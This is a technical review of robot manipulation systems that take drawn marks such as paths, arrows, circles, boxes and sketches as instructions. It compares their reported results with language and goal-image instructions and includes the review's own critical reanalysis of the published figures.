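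Lee and colleagues made the training paths by prompting Molmo, the VLM that MolmoAct is based on, to point to the gripper in every frame. Unlike the projection Gu and colleagues used, this method doesn't need a calibrated camera, but the paths contain any mistakes Molmo made.

To steer the robot, the user draws a line of up to five points on the camera image. Let I⁺ be the image with the line drawn over it. The model then computes

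p(a | I⁺, T)

and goes straight to the action, without generating a depth map or a path of its own. It learned to do this from a special set of examples, each with a camera image, the gripper's actual future path drawn on top, the instruction and the correct action. About 40 percent of the examples in its first stage of training had this form. The line has no height shading and no circles for the gripper, so the instruction has to make clear that the robot should grasp something.

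### Redirecting the robot to another bowl

Lee and colleagues tested steering with a clean bowl and a dirty bowl on a table. They first trained MolmoAct further on demonstrations of picking up each bowl. The main text lists 100 demonstrations, but the appendix lists 200. In half of those 200, the operator took other routes to the same bowl so that the model could learn how different lines correspond to different movements.

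Each trial began with an ambiguous instruction such as "pick up the bowl". When the model had planned a path to one bowl, the researchers tried to redirect it to the other, either with a drawn line or with a new sentence. Ten participants supplied the sentences. The researchers also tried new sentences on π0-FAST, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, after training it for the same task. They ran 15 trials of each method. The robot scored 0.5 for moving towards the correct bowl, 0.85 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it.

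| Method | Moved towards the right bowl | Grasped it | Lifted it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, drawn line | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 0.75 |
| MolmoAct, new sentence | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0.41 |
| π0-FAST, new sentence | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0.13 |

Lee and colleagues report a 75 percent success rate for drawn lines, but that figure is the average score. The robot completed the task in 7 of 15 trials (47 percent), still well above the 2 of 15 it completed with sentences.

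The line directed the arm to the intended bowl in all but one trial. In half of those 14 trials, however, the robot did not go on to lift the bowl. One possible reason is that the arm follows a drawn line across the image but moves imprecisely towards or away from the camera, a limitation that Lee and colleagues mention. They also found that steering by line did not work for more complicated tasks, and suspect this is because the model skips its own depth map.

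The comparison with language was somewhat uneven. The demonstrations came with only two instructions, one for each bowl, and the participants had to reword them by changing the verb, noun or adjective. Some of their sentences, such as "pick up the bowl with tissue", described the bowls in terms that the demonstrations had not used. The lines did not have this disadvantage, because half of the demonstrations were included to teach the model about lines. Testing the exact training instruction for the second bowl would show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar wording.

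The robot also had to choose between two objects, and a line can show which one just by ending at it. The scores don't measure how closely the gripper followed the rest of the line, so the experiment is better evidence that a drawn line can select a target than that it can specify a route.

### Two ways to supply the drawing

Drawing the line on the camera image suits a model built on a VLM, because the input is still an ordinary picture and the network needs no new parts. But the line hides whatever is under it, and may be hard to see against an object of a similar colour. Putting the drawing in separate channels leaves the camera image intact. It also lets colour represent exact numbers, such as progress and height, because the colours of the drawing don't mix with those of the scene. But the researchers have to change the network's first layer and train it to use the new channels.

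The two systems also differ in when the user can draw. RT-Trajectory receives one drawing, made on the first camera image, and uses it for the whole attempt. The camera has to stay still, or the line will no longer lie over the right objects. When an attempt fails, Gu and colleagues suggest trying again with a different drawing, so the user makes corrections between attempts.

MolmoAct processes a new image at every step, and the user can draw a line on any of them, so a person who sees the arm heading for the wrong bowl can redirect it on the way. But a person or program has to keep shortening or redrawing the line as the arm moves, because in the training examples the line always starts at the gripper and shows only the remaining path. If the line is left unchanged, the image soon stops resembling those examples.

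Long, winding routes are easier to specify in one complete drawing. The red shading shows which part comes first, even where the path crosses itself. Gu and colleagues demonstrated paths with several turns across a tabletop. Five points allow only four straight segments, so a MolmoAct user would have to give such a route in several parts.

### The successor model drops the path

The same research group released a successor, *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), in May 2026. It maps images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions directly to an action. A variant called MolmoAct2-Think generates a depth map first. The target output in the robot training examples is an action, a depth map, or a depth map followed by an action. None of the examples has a path as its target or includes a drawn one, and the method Fang and colleagues describe does not let a user steer the robot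 by drawing a line.

Fang and colleagues object that intermediate steps take too long. Earlier models, including MolmoAct, had to generate hundreds of tokens or whole predicted images before each action, so they were too slow to react to what was happening. MolmoAct2-Think reduces the delay by updating its depth map only where the camera image has changed. It still produces only 12.7 actions per second on the researchers' hardware, compared with 55.8 for MolmoAct2 without the depth map.

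Speed is a good reason to stop the model from planning a path at every step, but a weaker reason to stop letting users draw one, because MolmoAct already skipped planning when given a drawn path. Keeping that option would have required training examples with paths drawn on the images, and MolmoAct2's training recipe contains none.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, average success rose from 86.6 percent for MolmoAct to 97.2 percent for MolmoAct2. Fang and colleagues also changed the underlying VLM, the training data and the way the model produces actions, so the improvement doesn't show whether the planned path helped or hindered. LIBERO specifies every task in a sentence, so its scores don't measure whether a user can steer the model by drawing.

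## How are arrows, circles and other marks turned into robot actions?

A robot can turn marks into actions using either a modular system or a single trained model. In a modular system, separate programs interpret the symbols, locate them in space and steer the arm, much as the forklift's software classified a stroke and then applied fixed rules to it. Robotic Visual Instruction (RoVI), Li and colleagues' scheme of arrows and circles, works this way. A single trained model instead receives the marked image and outputs the movement, as RT-Trajectory does with a drawn path.

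In RoVI, a user draws an arrow to move an object or a circle to select one. To turn an object, the user combines the two, with the circle marking the pivot and the arrow showing how far to turn. Colours give the order of the steps. The software treats each arrow as a series of points, p₀ to pₙ. The gripper grasps the object at the tail, p₀, passes through the points along the shaft and finishes at the head, pₙ.

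### From a drawing to code and coordinates

The pipeline that carries out these drawings is VIEW (Visual Instruction Embodied Workflow). Suppose its camera points straight down at a table. A person uses a stylus to draw a green arrow from a cup, around a jar and onto a tray, then switches to blue to circle a toaster's knob and add a curved arrow for a quarter turn.

A VLM receives the camera image, the drawing and a standard prompt with instructions to locate the parts of each symbol, name the task, break it into steps and write Python code for them. The code can call the functions grasp, move, rotate and lift. In this example, it should call grasp and move for the green step, then grasp and rotate for the blue one.

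Li and colleagues get the exact coordinates from YOLOv8, a small and fast object detector, rather than from the VLM. They trained it on 2,000 images to find the start, waypoints and end of each arrow. Because the detector looks for parts of the symbols rather than for cups or toasters, unfamiliar objects should matter less. In a test on four images, its average error was between 7 and 19 pixels. Three general-purpose detectors, which search for whatever a text prompt describes (such as "green arrow tail"), were off by more than 50 pixels on average wherever they gave a result, but they had not been trained on the symbols.

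The detector made mistakes in cluttered images. It also missed any symbol that wasn't green, because most symbols in its training images were. According to Li, Gong and colleagues (2025) in *Robotic Visual Instruction Supplementary Material*, a colour filter dealt with both problems. For each step, the program turns every pixel white unless it has exactly that step's colour, then recolours the remaining lines green, so the detector processes one green drawing on a white background at a time. The filter relies on the drawing software's preset colours, so it would probably erase an arrow drawn on a real table with a felt pen.

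### From pixels to movement

A depth camera measures the distance z to the surface at each pixel, so VIEW can reverse the pinhole formula:

x = u·z/f and y = v·z/f

Suppose the focal length is 600 pixels, the arrow's tail lies 180 pixels left of the image centre and 60 below it, and the rim of the cup is 0.9 metres from the camera. The grasp point is then 0.27 metres to the left of the camera's line of view and 0.09 metres towards the bottom of the picture.

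The arm also needs a gripper orientation, which the user has not drawn. An existing program called AnyGrasp proposes many grasps from the colour and depth images, and VIEW uses the one nearest to the arrow's tail.

The remaining points become a list of target poses e₁ to e_N. At each time t, the controller tries to reduce the cost of reaching the current target i:

Lᵢ(t) = αᵢ·δ_trans(t) + (1 − αᵢ)·δ_rot(t)

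δ_trans(t) = ‖eₜ − eᵢ‖ and δ_rot(t) = |θₜ − θᵢ|

Here eₜ is the gripper's current pose, θₜ is its current angle of rotation and θᵢ is the target angle. When the cost falls to a small threshold ε, the controller moves on to target i + 1. The weight αᵢ is 1 for a movement and 0 for a rotation, so only the distance to the next point counts while the robot carries the cup, and only the angle counts while it turns the knob.

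VIEW calculates the target angle from the lines vᵢ and vᵢ₊₁ that join the pivot to two successive points on the arrow:

θᵢ = arccos( vᵢ·vᵢ₊₁ / (‖vᵢ‖ ‖vᵢ₊₁‖) )

For a quarter turn, the two lines are perpendicular and the formula gives 90 degrees. It gives the same angle for clockwise and anticlockwise turns, so another part of the program has to supply the direction.

VIEW's cost function measures the distance to points on the drawing, so VIEW checks the arm's progress against the drawing throughout, which RT-Trajectory never does. Between waypoints, a motion planner chooses a collision-free route, so the arm follows a drawn curve closely only if the detector finds enough waypoints along it.

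### Eight tasks on real arms

Li and colleagues tested two versions of VIEW, one with GPT-4o as its VLM and one with LLaVA-13B, a smaller open model that they had trained further on marked images. They compared them with VoxPoser and CoPa, which take sentences as input and also used GPT-4o. Each system attempted each of eight tasks ten times. The table groups the tasks and gives the number of successes.

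| Tasks | VoxPoser | CoPa | VIEW, GPT-4o | VIEW, LLaVA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a route (20 trials) | 3 | 4 | 14 | 16 |
| Choosing among similar objects (10 trials) | 1 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Other single-step tasks (20 trials) | 16 | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| Several steps (30 trials) | 8 | 9 | 24 | 25 |
| All tasks (80 trials) | 28 | 36 | 66 | 70 |

The two versions of VIEW succeeded in 82.5 and 87.5 percent of trials, and CoPa succeeded in 45 percent. The paper reports an average of 43.8 percent for VoxPoser, but VoxPoser's eight results average 35 percent.

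On the two other single-step tasks, the systems that took sentences as input did almost as well as VIEW. They did much worse when the route mattered or the task had several steps, and they failed every trial of one of the two route tasks. Twenty people rated videos of the trials for accuracy of path and final position, and they also saw the largest differences on the route tasks and the task with similar objects. In three simulated tasks, VIEW also did better than policies conditioned on language or goal images.

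These experiments compare whole systems. VoxPoser and CoPa have to find objects from their names, whereas VIEW uses a detector built for its own symbols, and the user points to the right spot. The results therefore show that marks work well with a pipeline built for them, but not how much of the advantage comes from the marks.

More recent modular systems accept freer drawings. *AnyUser* (2026) converts sketches on a photograph into positions in the robot's workspace and maps lines and outlined areas to different actions. In one demonstration, a seven-jointed KUKA arm wiped the parts of a cluttered table that the user had marked.

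### Wrong descriptions, right movements

Li and colleagues tested how well VLMs interpret the marks by having people check whether each model named the task correctly and broke it into the right steps. GPT-4o averaged 81 percent on the eight real tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 70 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 68 percent. All three models date from 2024, and their accuracy varied between tasks. For example, Claude failed completely on a task that the other two always described correctly. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored zero.

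LLaVA-13B scored only 38 percent, yet the version of VIEW that used it was more successful on the real arms than the other version. On one task, LLaVA-13B never gave a correct description, but the robot succeeded all ten times.

The robot can act correctly even when the model misdescribes part of the image, because the code only has to call the right functions in the right order, and the detector supplies the positions. If the model mistakes a lemon for an orange, the gripper still goes to the place the person circled. LLaVA-13B was trained on RoVI Book, a set of 15,000 questions and answers about marked images. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and people helped filter them. Li and colleagues found that this training greatly reduced mistakes in the choice and order of actions, while mistakes about what the image showed did less harm.

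The modular approach lets a person read the VLM's interpretation before the arm moves, but this result makes that less of an advantage. With LLaVA-13B, a user who trusted the description would often stop a robot that was about to act correctly. It would be better to check the list of function calls, though most people would find it harder to read.

### Loose and geometric drawings

In early trials, the VLMs often confused an arrow's head with its tail, or left with right. They also misread curved arrows that meant "move along this curve" as instructions to rotate. Li and colleagues therefore described arrows in the prompt and designed a more regular "geometric" style, in which the arrowhead is a plain triangle and a circle marks the point to grasp. They compared this style with a loose, hand-drawn one. Each model's score is the proportion of tasks it described and planned correctly.

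| Model | Loose | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the neater, geometric style is easier for VLMs to understand, but among GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, only GPT-4o improved with it. Most of its gain came from rotation tasks, where its score rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Gemini's score on the same tasks fell from 1.0 to 0.6.

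Later models were still sensitive to the appearance of marks. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, on questions about marked points in photographs, such as which of two points is closer to the camera. Changes to the size, shape and colour of the markers and the position of the labels shifted accuracy on the same questions by up to 21 percent, and no style was best for every model. The markers were dots and squares, not arrows, and the models did not control robots. But the results suggest that a designer should choose the drawing style for a particular VLM and test it again whenever the VLM changes.

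Models may have difficulty with arrows partly because their training data rarely describes which way arrows point. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) examined the text used to train LLaVA-1.5, which identifies the direction of arrows in diagrams barely better than chance. Only 161 of about 558,000 examples in the first stage of training described an arrow's direction, and 646 of about 665,000 in the second. The count covers one model and doesn't include what the images show, so it only suggests a possible cause.

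### Drawing the gripper's pose

Another way to deal with misread symbols is to train the model that produces the movement on a fixed set of marks. *CrayonRobo* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different group than RoVI, uses four marks. A blue dot shows where the gripper should touch the object. A red line shows which way the gripper points, and a green line shows a second axis, which determines how far the gripper is twisted. A yellow line shows which way to move after contact.

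The marks can overlap, so a program also measures them from the pixel colours and adds the numbers to the text prompt. The model then outputs the contact point and the three directions in space, once for each key moment rather than in a continuous loop. A task with several steps needs a marked image for each step. Turning a knob needs two, one with the gripper's pose at contact and one with its pose after the turn.

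The training examples came from a simulator, where a gripper tried to move parts of objects such as doors, drawers and laptop lids. The researchers recorded about 10,000 successful attempts and projected the gripper's directions onto the image to make the marks, another case of hindsight labelling. Part of the training loss compares the model's answer with the drawing. For each line, it adds

1 − cos φ

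where φ is the angle between the drawn line and the direction that the model predicted, projected back onto the image. The term is 0 when the two coincide and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Adding it raised success by three percentage points on familiar types of object and two points on new ones.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested how much each mark contributes by supplying the marks one after another. They counted a trial as a success if the part of the object moved far enough.

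| Information supplied | Familiar types of object | New types of object |
|---|---|---|
| Contact point | 42% | 37% |
| Contact point and pointing direction | 55% | 50% |
| Contact point and both gripper axes | 70% | 68% |
| All four marks | 74% | 72% |
| All four as numbers, with nothing drawn | 69% | 68% |

The gripper's two axes made the largest difference, which also explains the comparison with RT-Trajectory. The researchers rebuilt RT-Trajectory because its code was not public. Their version used the same underlying model as CrayonRobo and succeeded in 57 and 52 percent of trials. It put the gripper in the right place but often at the wrong angle for a door or lid, because a drawn path doesn't specify the angle.

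In the last row of the table, a model that received the numbers but no drawn marks did nearly as well as the full system. Li, Xu and colleagues correctly conclude that the drawing and the numbers work better together, but most of the useful information was in the numbers. They did not report a test with drawn marks alone, so it is unclear how well the model can interpret the lines without the numbers. This may not matter to the user, because drawing a line is much easier than typing its coordinates.

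The system also worked on a real arm without further training on real images. With marks drawn by hand, it succeeded in 32 of 40 trials across five tasks, including opening a microwave and wiping a table. In simulation, errors of up to 20 percent in the directions reduced its performance only slightly, so the lines need not be exact. It cannot steer around obstacles on its own.

### A marked copy of the camera image

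CrayonRobo plans single moments, whereas *VP-VLA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLA that acts continuously. The system usually draws its own marks. A VLM splits the instruction into steps and names the object and destination for the current step. SAM3, a model that outlines named objects in images, then locates them. The system draws a crosshair on the centre of the object to pick up, or a box around the place to put it down. The policy receives the instruction, the original camera images and a marked copy of the overhead view.

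The marks change when the gripper opens or closes, which the system treats as a sign that a step may have ended. For example, to put a bottle in a cabinet and shut the door, the policy gets a crosshair on the bottle, then a box in the cabinet, then a crosshair on the door.

In training, the model also had to state the coordinates of the mark at these moments. Wang and colleagues add this second exercise to the usual objective of copying the demonstrator:

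L = L_action + λ·L_grounding

with λ = 0.1, and with the second term counted only in the first frame and when the gripper changes state. The exercise turned out to be essential. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 trials each, the same type of policy without marks succeeded in 48.8 percent of trials. With marks but without the exercise, it reached 49.4 percent, and with both, 53.8 percent. So the marks had almost no effect until training forced the model to locate them. Qian, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-VIFO*, found a related gap in current VLAs between understanding a mark and acting on it.

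The form of the mark also mattered. Replacing the crosshair with a dot lowered success to 47.3 percent, below that of the policy without marks. Wang and colleagues think the model treated such a small mark as noise. Success was 50.8 percent when the marks were drawn directly on the main camera image, as MolmoAct does with its lines, and 53.8 percent with a separate marked copy. This favours leaving the original image unmarked, although with 1,200 trials per version, the three-point difference could still be chance.

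On a real arm, the marks helped most with unfamiliar objects. When the robot had to pick up an egg of a named colour, the policy with marks succeeded in 77 percent of trials with the training colours and 75 percent with two new ones. The policy without marks fell from 58 to 29 percent. The policy with marks only had to go to the crosshair, because the planner and SAM3 had already found the right egg.

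*Action with Visual Primitives* (2026) objects that systems which draw marks in one stage and act on them in another are slow and pass errors from the first to the second. In VP-VLA, the planner takes about 0.8 seconds and SAM3 about 0.4, compared with 0.1 seconds for the policy to compute its next group of actions. The delay is tolerable because the planner runs only a few times per task. Errors are harder to contain, because a policy trained to follow the crosshair will tend to follow it even when it marks the wrong object.

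A person can prevent some of these errors by drawing the mark. Wang and colleagues tested this with a four-by-four egg carton, drawing a box by hand around the cell where the egg should go. The policy without marks received only a sentence, such as "line 2, column 4". The robot scored 1 for placing the egg in the correct cell, 0.5 for an adjacent cell and 0.25 for a diagonal one. On cells used in training, the policy with marks earned 91 percent of the possible points, and the policy without them earned 71 percent.

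For four cells that had not been targets in training, the scores were 69 and 55 percent. The box was in the right place each time, so a misunderstood sentence cannot explain the marked version's lower score. On two of the four cells, the marked version earned only about half the points, and on one of those it did slightly worse than the policy without marks. It had evidently learned to follow boxes partly by relying on where they had appeared before. VIEW avoids this weakness because it calculates a mark's position from the pixel and the depth reading in the same way for every cell.

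## How much of what a person wants does a drawing convey?

A person who gives a robot a task would accept some outcomes and reject others. An instruction conveys their intention to the extent that it narrows the possible outcomes to the ones they would accept. With a few assumptions, this can be measured.

### Counting the outcomes that remain

Suppose a person wants a robot to put a cup on a table that measures 100 by 60 centimetres. Dividing the table into two-centimetre squares gives 50 × 30 = 1,500 cells where the cup could go. If N outcomes were possible before the instruction and n remain after it, the instruction conveys

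log₂(N/n) bits

so each additional bit halves the number of remaining outcomes.

The sentence "put the cup to the right of the plate" narrows the 1,500 cells to those on that side of the plate, say 300, so it conveys log₂(1,500/300), or about 2.3 bits. A drawn spot that covers four cells conveys log₂(1,500/4), or about 8.6 bits. A longer sentence could match the spot by giving distances in centimetres, but the person would have to estimate them.

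This count treats all cells as equally likely. But few people who say "to the right of the plate" want the cup in the far corner, so a listener with common sense learns more than 2.3 bits from the sentence.

More bits aren't always better. If the person would accept the cup anywhere to the right of the plate, the sentence already conveys everything they want, and the spot rules out 296 acceptable cells. If their hand slips and the spot lands ten centimetres away, the instruction is just as narrow but may exclude every cell they would have accepted. The number of bits measures how much of the person's intention an instruction conveys only if the outcomes they would accept are among those it leaves open.

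A goal image fixes the cup to a single cell, which takes 10.6 bits. If a salt cellar is also on the table, the image fixes its cell too, for a total of 21.1 bits. Someone who only wants the cup in one of four cells needs to convey only 8.6 of those bits. The other 12 or so specify details the person does not care about. If somebody moves the salt cellar after the image is taken, a robot that matches the image exactly will try to move it back.

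Robot experiments measure whether the robot does what the person wanted, not how many bits of information the instruction conveys. Success depends on both the information in the instruction and how well the policy uses it, so even a perfectly clear instruction scores badly if the policy never learned to follow that kind of instruction.

### Goal photographs in a cluttered scene

Sundaresan and colleagues tested whether the extra detail in a photograph misleads a policy. They reused the 15 scenarios in which the robot moves one object near another, but added five to nine other objects to the table after setting up the scene. They compared RT-Sketch with RT-Goal-Image, which takes a photograph of the finished scene as input.

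| Measure | RT-Sketch | RT-Goal-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the original scenes (pixels) | 3.49 | 3.89 |
| Error with extra objects (pixels) | 4.78 | 7.95 |
| Excessive retrying in the original scenes | 6% | 33% |
| Excessive retrying with extra objects | 13% | 67% |

The extra objects doubled RT-Goal-Image's error and raised RT-Sketch's by about a third. RT-Goal-Image often picked up the wrong object, put it down and started again. In one trial it took a blue can instead of a blue bag of crisps. RT-Sketch mostly ignored objects that were not in the sketch, although it once knocked over a can when it was supposed to put another can beside it. RT-Goal-Image retried in 10 of 15 trials and RT-Sketch in 2, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

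The goal photographs apparently came from the original scenes, without the extra objects. If so, they were out of date as well as too detailed, since they showed bare table where there were now five to nine objects. This can easily happen at home, when a table fills up after someone photographs it. But then the test doesn't show how RT-Goal-Image would do with a photograph that included the clutter. RT-Sketch also had the advantage of training on more varied goals.

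A person can use a sketch to leave a choice open on purpose. In one trial, the drawn fruit could have stood for any of several fruits on the table, and moving any of them would have been correct, whereas a photograph would have specified one.

### Sentences that leave a choice open

Sundaresan and colleagues also compared RT-Sketch with RT-1, the policy that takes sentences, in 15 scenarios where they considered the wording ambiguous. RT-Sketch had an average error of 4.45 pixels, against 8.03 for RT-1. It retried excessively in 13 percent of trials, against 40 percent for RT-1. Volunteers rated RT-Sketch more than twice as highly, both for doing the task and for putting the objects in the right place.

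Only one of the three kinds of instruction in the scenarios is ambiguous in the ordinary sense. "Move apple near orange" doesn't specify which orange if there are several. With three oranges, the robot needs another log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, to identify the right one.

"Move left apple near orange" specifies which apple to move, but RT-1 failed with such instructions because its training had not covered words like "left" used in this way. When told to move a bag of crisps to the left, it tried to open a drawer. The third kind of instruction was more abstract, such as "complete the rainbow" for a row of coloured objects. A person looking at the table would probably understand it, but RT-1 could not carry it out. The combined result therefore reflects both the vagueness of language and the limited vocabulary of a policy from 2022.

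Sundaresan and colleagues did not test goal photographs in these scenarios. A photograph would also show which orange to move, so sketches' advantage over RT-1 may apply to pictures in general. They also did not test sentences in the cluttered scenarios. A sentence doesn't mention irrelevant objects, so RT-1 might have coped with the clutter. The case for sketches is that they did reasonably well in both situations.

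### An earlier study in which photographs did better

In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) had reached a less favourable result for drawings, without training a policy on them. They used existing image models to find images of a completed task among recordings of a simulated robot in a kitchen. One of these models was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

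CLIP converts each picture into a list of numbers, ψ. The user supplies a picture of the starting state, G₀, and one of the goal, G₁, for instance a closed and an open microwave. The program compares the change between them with the change from the robot's first image, X₀, to a later one, Xₜ:

cos(ψ(Xₜ) − ψ(X₀), ψ(G₁) − ψ(G₀))

The score is close to 1 if the two changes point in the same direction. Cui and colleagues ranked the recorded images by this score and counted how many of the top 25 showed the completed task.

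| Specification | Correct images in the top 25 |
|---|---|
| Photographs of the same scene | 90.8% |
| Photographs from the internet | 60.7% |
| Drawings | 41.9% |
| Text | 9.8% |
| Random choice | 11.4% |

The drawings contained useful information, since the results were much better than chance, but those results ranged from 0 to 98 percent depending on the task. Sundaresan and colleagues attribute the difference to training. RT-Sketch had learned from about 80,000 demonstrations with sketches, whereas CLIP had no such training in comparing drawings with robot images.

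The tasks in the two studies also differed. The best photographs in the kitchen test showed the robot's own scene, with the same colours, lighting and camera angle, while the drawings came from a general collection. Cui and colleagues also say that their method doesn't suit goals defined by an object's location, which are what goal sketches mainly specify. Their result shows that photographs work better with a model that has not learned to use drawings, but not that drawings carry too little information for a policy that has learned to use them.

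### Arrows, photographs and sentences in simulation

Li and colleagues compared arrows and circles, sentences, and goal photographs as instructions in a simulator, using three tasks in cluttered scenes with ten trials per task. VIEW, their pipeline for arrows and circles, succeeded in 23 of 30 trials. RT-1-X, a version of RT-1 trained on data from many robots, succeeded in 6 when given sentences. Octo, another general-purpose policy, succeeded in 4 with goal photographs and 1 with sentences.

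In plots of six successful attempts for each format, arrows produced similar routes and final positions across attempts. With goal photographs, the final positions agreed but the routes varied, and with sentences both varied. These differences are expected, given which parts of the task each format specifies.

The success rates are weaker evidence about the formats, because VIEW combines several specialised programs, whereas RT-1-X and Octo produce movements directly from images and had to cope with new tasks in unfamiliar clutter. RT-1-X and Octo never completed the multi-step task, whatever input they received.

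Octo is the only policy that was tested with two formats, photographs and sentences. The difference between its results, 4 and 1 successes out of 30, could easily be due to chance.

### One policy, with a description or a box

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Point What You Mean*, made a much closer comparison. They trained one version of π0.5, a 2025 VLA from Physical Intelligence, on detailed descriptions alone, and another, Point-VLA, on both descriptions and boxes drawn around the target. When Point-VLA receives a box, the text gives only the action, such as "pick up". The box is drawn on the first image from the overhead camera, and the policy receives this marked image along with its current camera views throughout the task.

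The researchers collected about two hours of demonstrations for each of 12 scenes and ran 30 trials per scene. The robot could retry twice. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

| Task | Description | Drawn box |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an irregular piece of clay from a pile | 30.0 | 96.7 |
| Pick an unfamiliar object | 57.5 | 92.5 |
| Pick one bottle in a cluttered scene | 43.3 | 94.3 |
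| Pick an egg from a given slot | 10.0 | 86.7 |
| Place a cup on a bare table | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| Place an egg in a given slot | 23.3 | 90.0 |
| Average | 32.4 | 92.5 |

The policy with descriptions succeeded in only 10 percent of trials, although the words should have been enough for most of the picking tasks. The egg tray, for example, has 16 slots, so identifying one takes 4 bits, which "row 2, column 3" supplies as long as everyone counts from the same corner.

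Yu and colleagues gave the same descriptions to two VLMs, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen-VL-Max. The models found the right object about 70 percent of the time in clutter and 60 percent in the tray. The researchers conclude that the descriptions were unambiguous and that the policy could not turn them into the right movement. Their conclusion is convincing for the eggs but less so for the bottles. With eight identical bottles on the desk, one instruction asked for a bottle in the middle, "to the right of the leftmost bottles", which the researchers themselves call ambiguous in their introduction.

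The researchers classify the bare table as a case language cannot express, but their instruction gave the distances: 15 centimetres to the right and 10 forward. The test allowed an error of up to 10 centimetres. A circle of that radius covers about 79 cells of the table in the earlier example, so the task required only about 4.3 bits. Because the task was quite coarse, the policy's failure is weak evidence about how precisely language can specify a position.

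The researchers also trained a version that received the box's corner coordinates as numbers in the text, with nothing drawn on the image, to separate the effect of the box's information from that of its form. In one of the four tests, they moved the egg tray by up to 10 centimetres during the attempt.

| Form of the instruction | Eggs, tray still | Eggs, tray moved | Bottles | Bare table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
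| Description | 10% | 13% | 43% | 30% |
| Coordinates as text | 70% | 37% | 83% | 73% |
| Box drawn on the image | 87% | 80% | 94% | 95% |

When the tray stayed still, replacing the description with coordinates added 60 percentage points, and drawing the box added only 17 more, so most of the improvement came from giving the policy a location it could use. Drawing mattered far more when the tray moved, because the marked image still showed which egg in the tray the person had chosen, while the coordinates pointed to the old position.

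Yu and colleagues say that coordinates and the drawn box contain the same information. That is true while the tray stays still. Once the tray has moved, it is true only if the policy given coordinates also kept the original image, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it did.

The distinction between information and form matters for predicting whether drawing will keep its advantage. If descriptions contain enough information but policies fail to use it, better training could remove that advantage. The distinction may not matter much to users, since drawing a box around an egg is easier than typing the coordinates of the box's corners.

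### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Some evidence suggests that training can help. After learning from both formats, Point-VLA followed purely verbal instructions about position better than the version trained only on words. This held for all three kinds of instruction that Yu and colleagues tested: relative positions, rows and columns, and positions next to another object.

In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan and colleagues (2026) found that words worked as well as a mark did on a small set of tasks. They trained π0.5 on 231 demonstrations of handling instruments and scored five steps of the procedure, with five trials per step. Two of the steps required choosing the correct container.

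One version received a ring drawn around the destination and an instruction that referred only to the "highlighted" container, and it completed all 25 trials. Without the ring, it completed 5 of the 10 container trials, about what guessing between two containers would give. Another version, trained to align its attention with the target, received an unmarked image and the word "left" or "right", and it also completed all 25 trials.

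Choosing between left and right takes one bit. The result shows that a current policy can get that bit from a word as reliably as from a drawing, but not that words would work as well for specifying one of 16 slots or a point on a bare table. In the egg-carton test of VP-VLA, also from 2026, a drawn box did better than words. The gap was much smaller than in Point-VLA's egg tests, but VP-VLA's scoring gave points for near misses, so the gaps aren't directly comparable.

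In tests on household scenes, *AnyUser*, the 2026 system that accepts sketches on a photograph, completed 60.9 percent of tasks with all its inputs. It completed 59.4 percent without the user's words, 41.3 percent without the photograph and 32.1 percent without the sketch.

These figures exaggerate the importance of the sketch. The words in the dataset are short additions such as "wipe countertop avoiding plant", not written to specify the whole task. The tests also define many tasks by the sketched path, so a version without the sketch would have to guess it. A fair comparison would give that version a full verbal description of the route.

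Many systems use words and marks to specify different parts of a task. MOO, an earlier policy, for example, takes the action from words and the object from a mask laid over it. *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors* (2026) explores omitting language when visual marks are present. That can work only if the marks also make the action clear. A box around a bottle identifies the bottle but doesn't specify whether to lift it or knock it over.

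Drawings no longer seem to have an advantage over verbal descriptions for simple choices between a few objects or places. They still had a clear advantage for exact positions and crowded scenes in the most direct comparison, but that comparison dates from December 2025. Repeating it with a stronger policy and equally informative descriptions would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Who did the drawing?

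A format conveys a person's intention only if that person can use it. One annotator drew all the sketches in RT-Sketch's main tests. To check whether the policy depended on this person's style, Sundaresan and colleagues asked six other people to each draw the goals of five scenarios. Twenty-two people then rated how well the robot's results matched the drawings. The ratings were about as high as for the original sketches and did not drop noticeably for any of the six.

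All six people traced photographs of the finished scene. Tracing removes most differences in drawing skill, so the test shows only that the policy tolerates different pen strokes.

In *L2D2* (Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2025), 12 people who had never used a drawing interface for robots drew paths to teach a robot to put a block in a bin and to scoop from a bowl with a spoon. The drawings served as training data rather than as commands for each run. Software converted them into movements in space and trained a policy on those movements and a few joystick demonstrations.

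After practicing each method for five minutes, the participants gave either five joystick demonstrations per task or, with L2D2, four drawings and one joystick demonstration. The researchers pooled everyone's data to train the policies. The two methods led to similar success rates, but L2D2 took significantly less time. Participants found L2D2 about as easy and intuitive as the joystick, and felt it took less effort. Eight of the 12 preferred drawing.

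Some of the saving in time and effort came from L2D2's image editing rather than from drawing. L2D2 edits the image to put the objects in new places before each drawing, whereas joystick users had to rearrange the real objects by hand. Mehta and colleagues credit this feature for the lower effort. A joystick user with an assistant to move the objects might have found the two methods much closer in time and effort.

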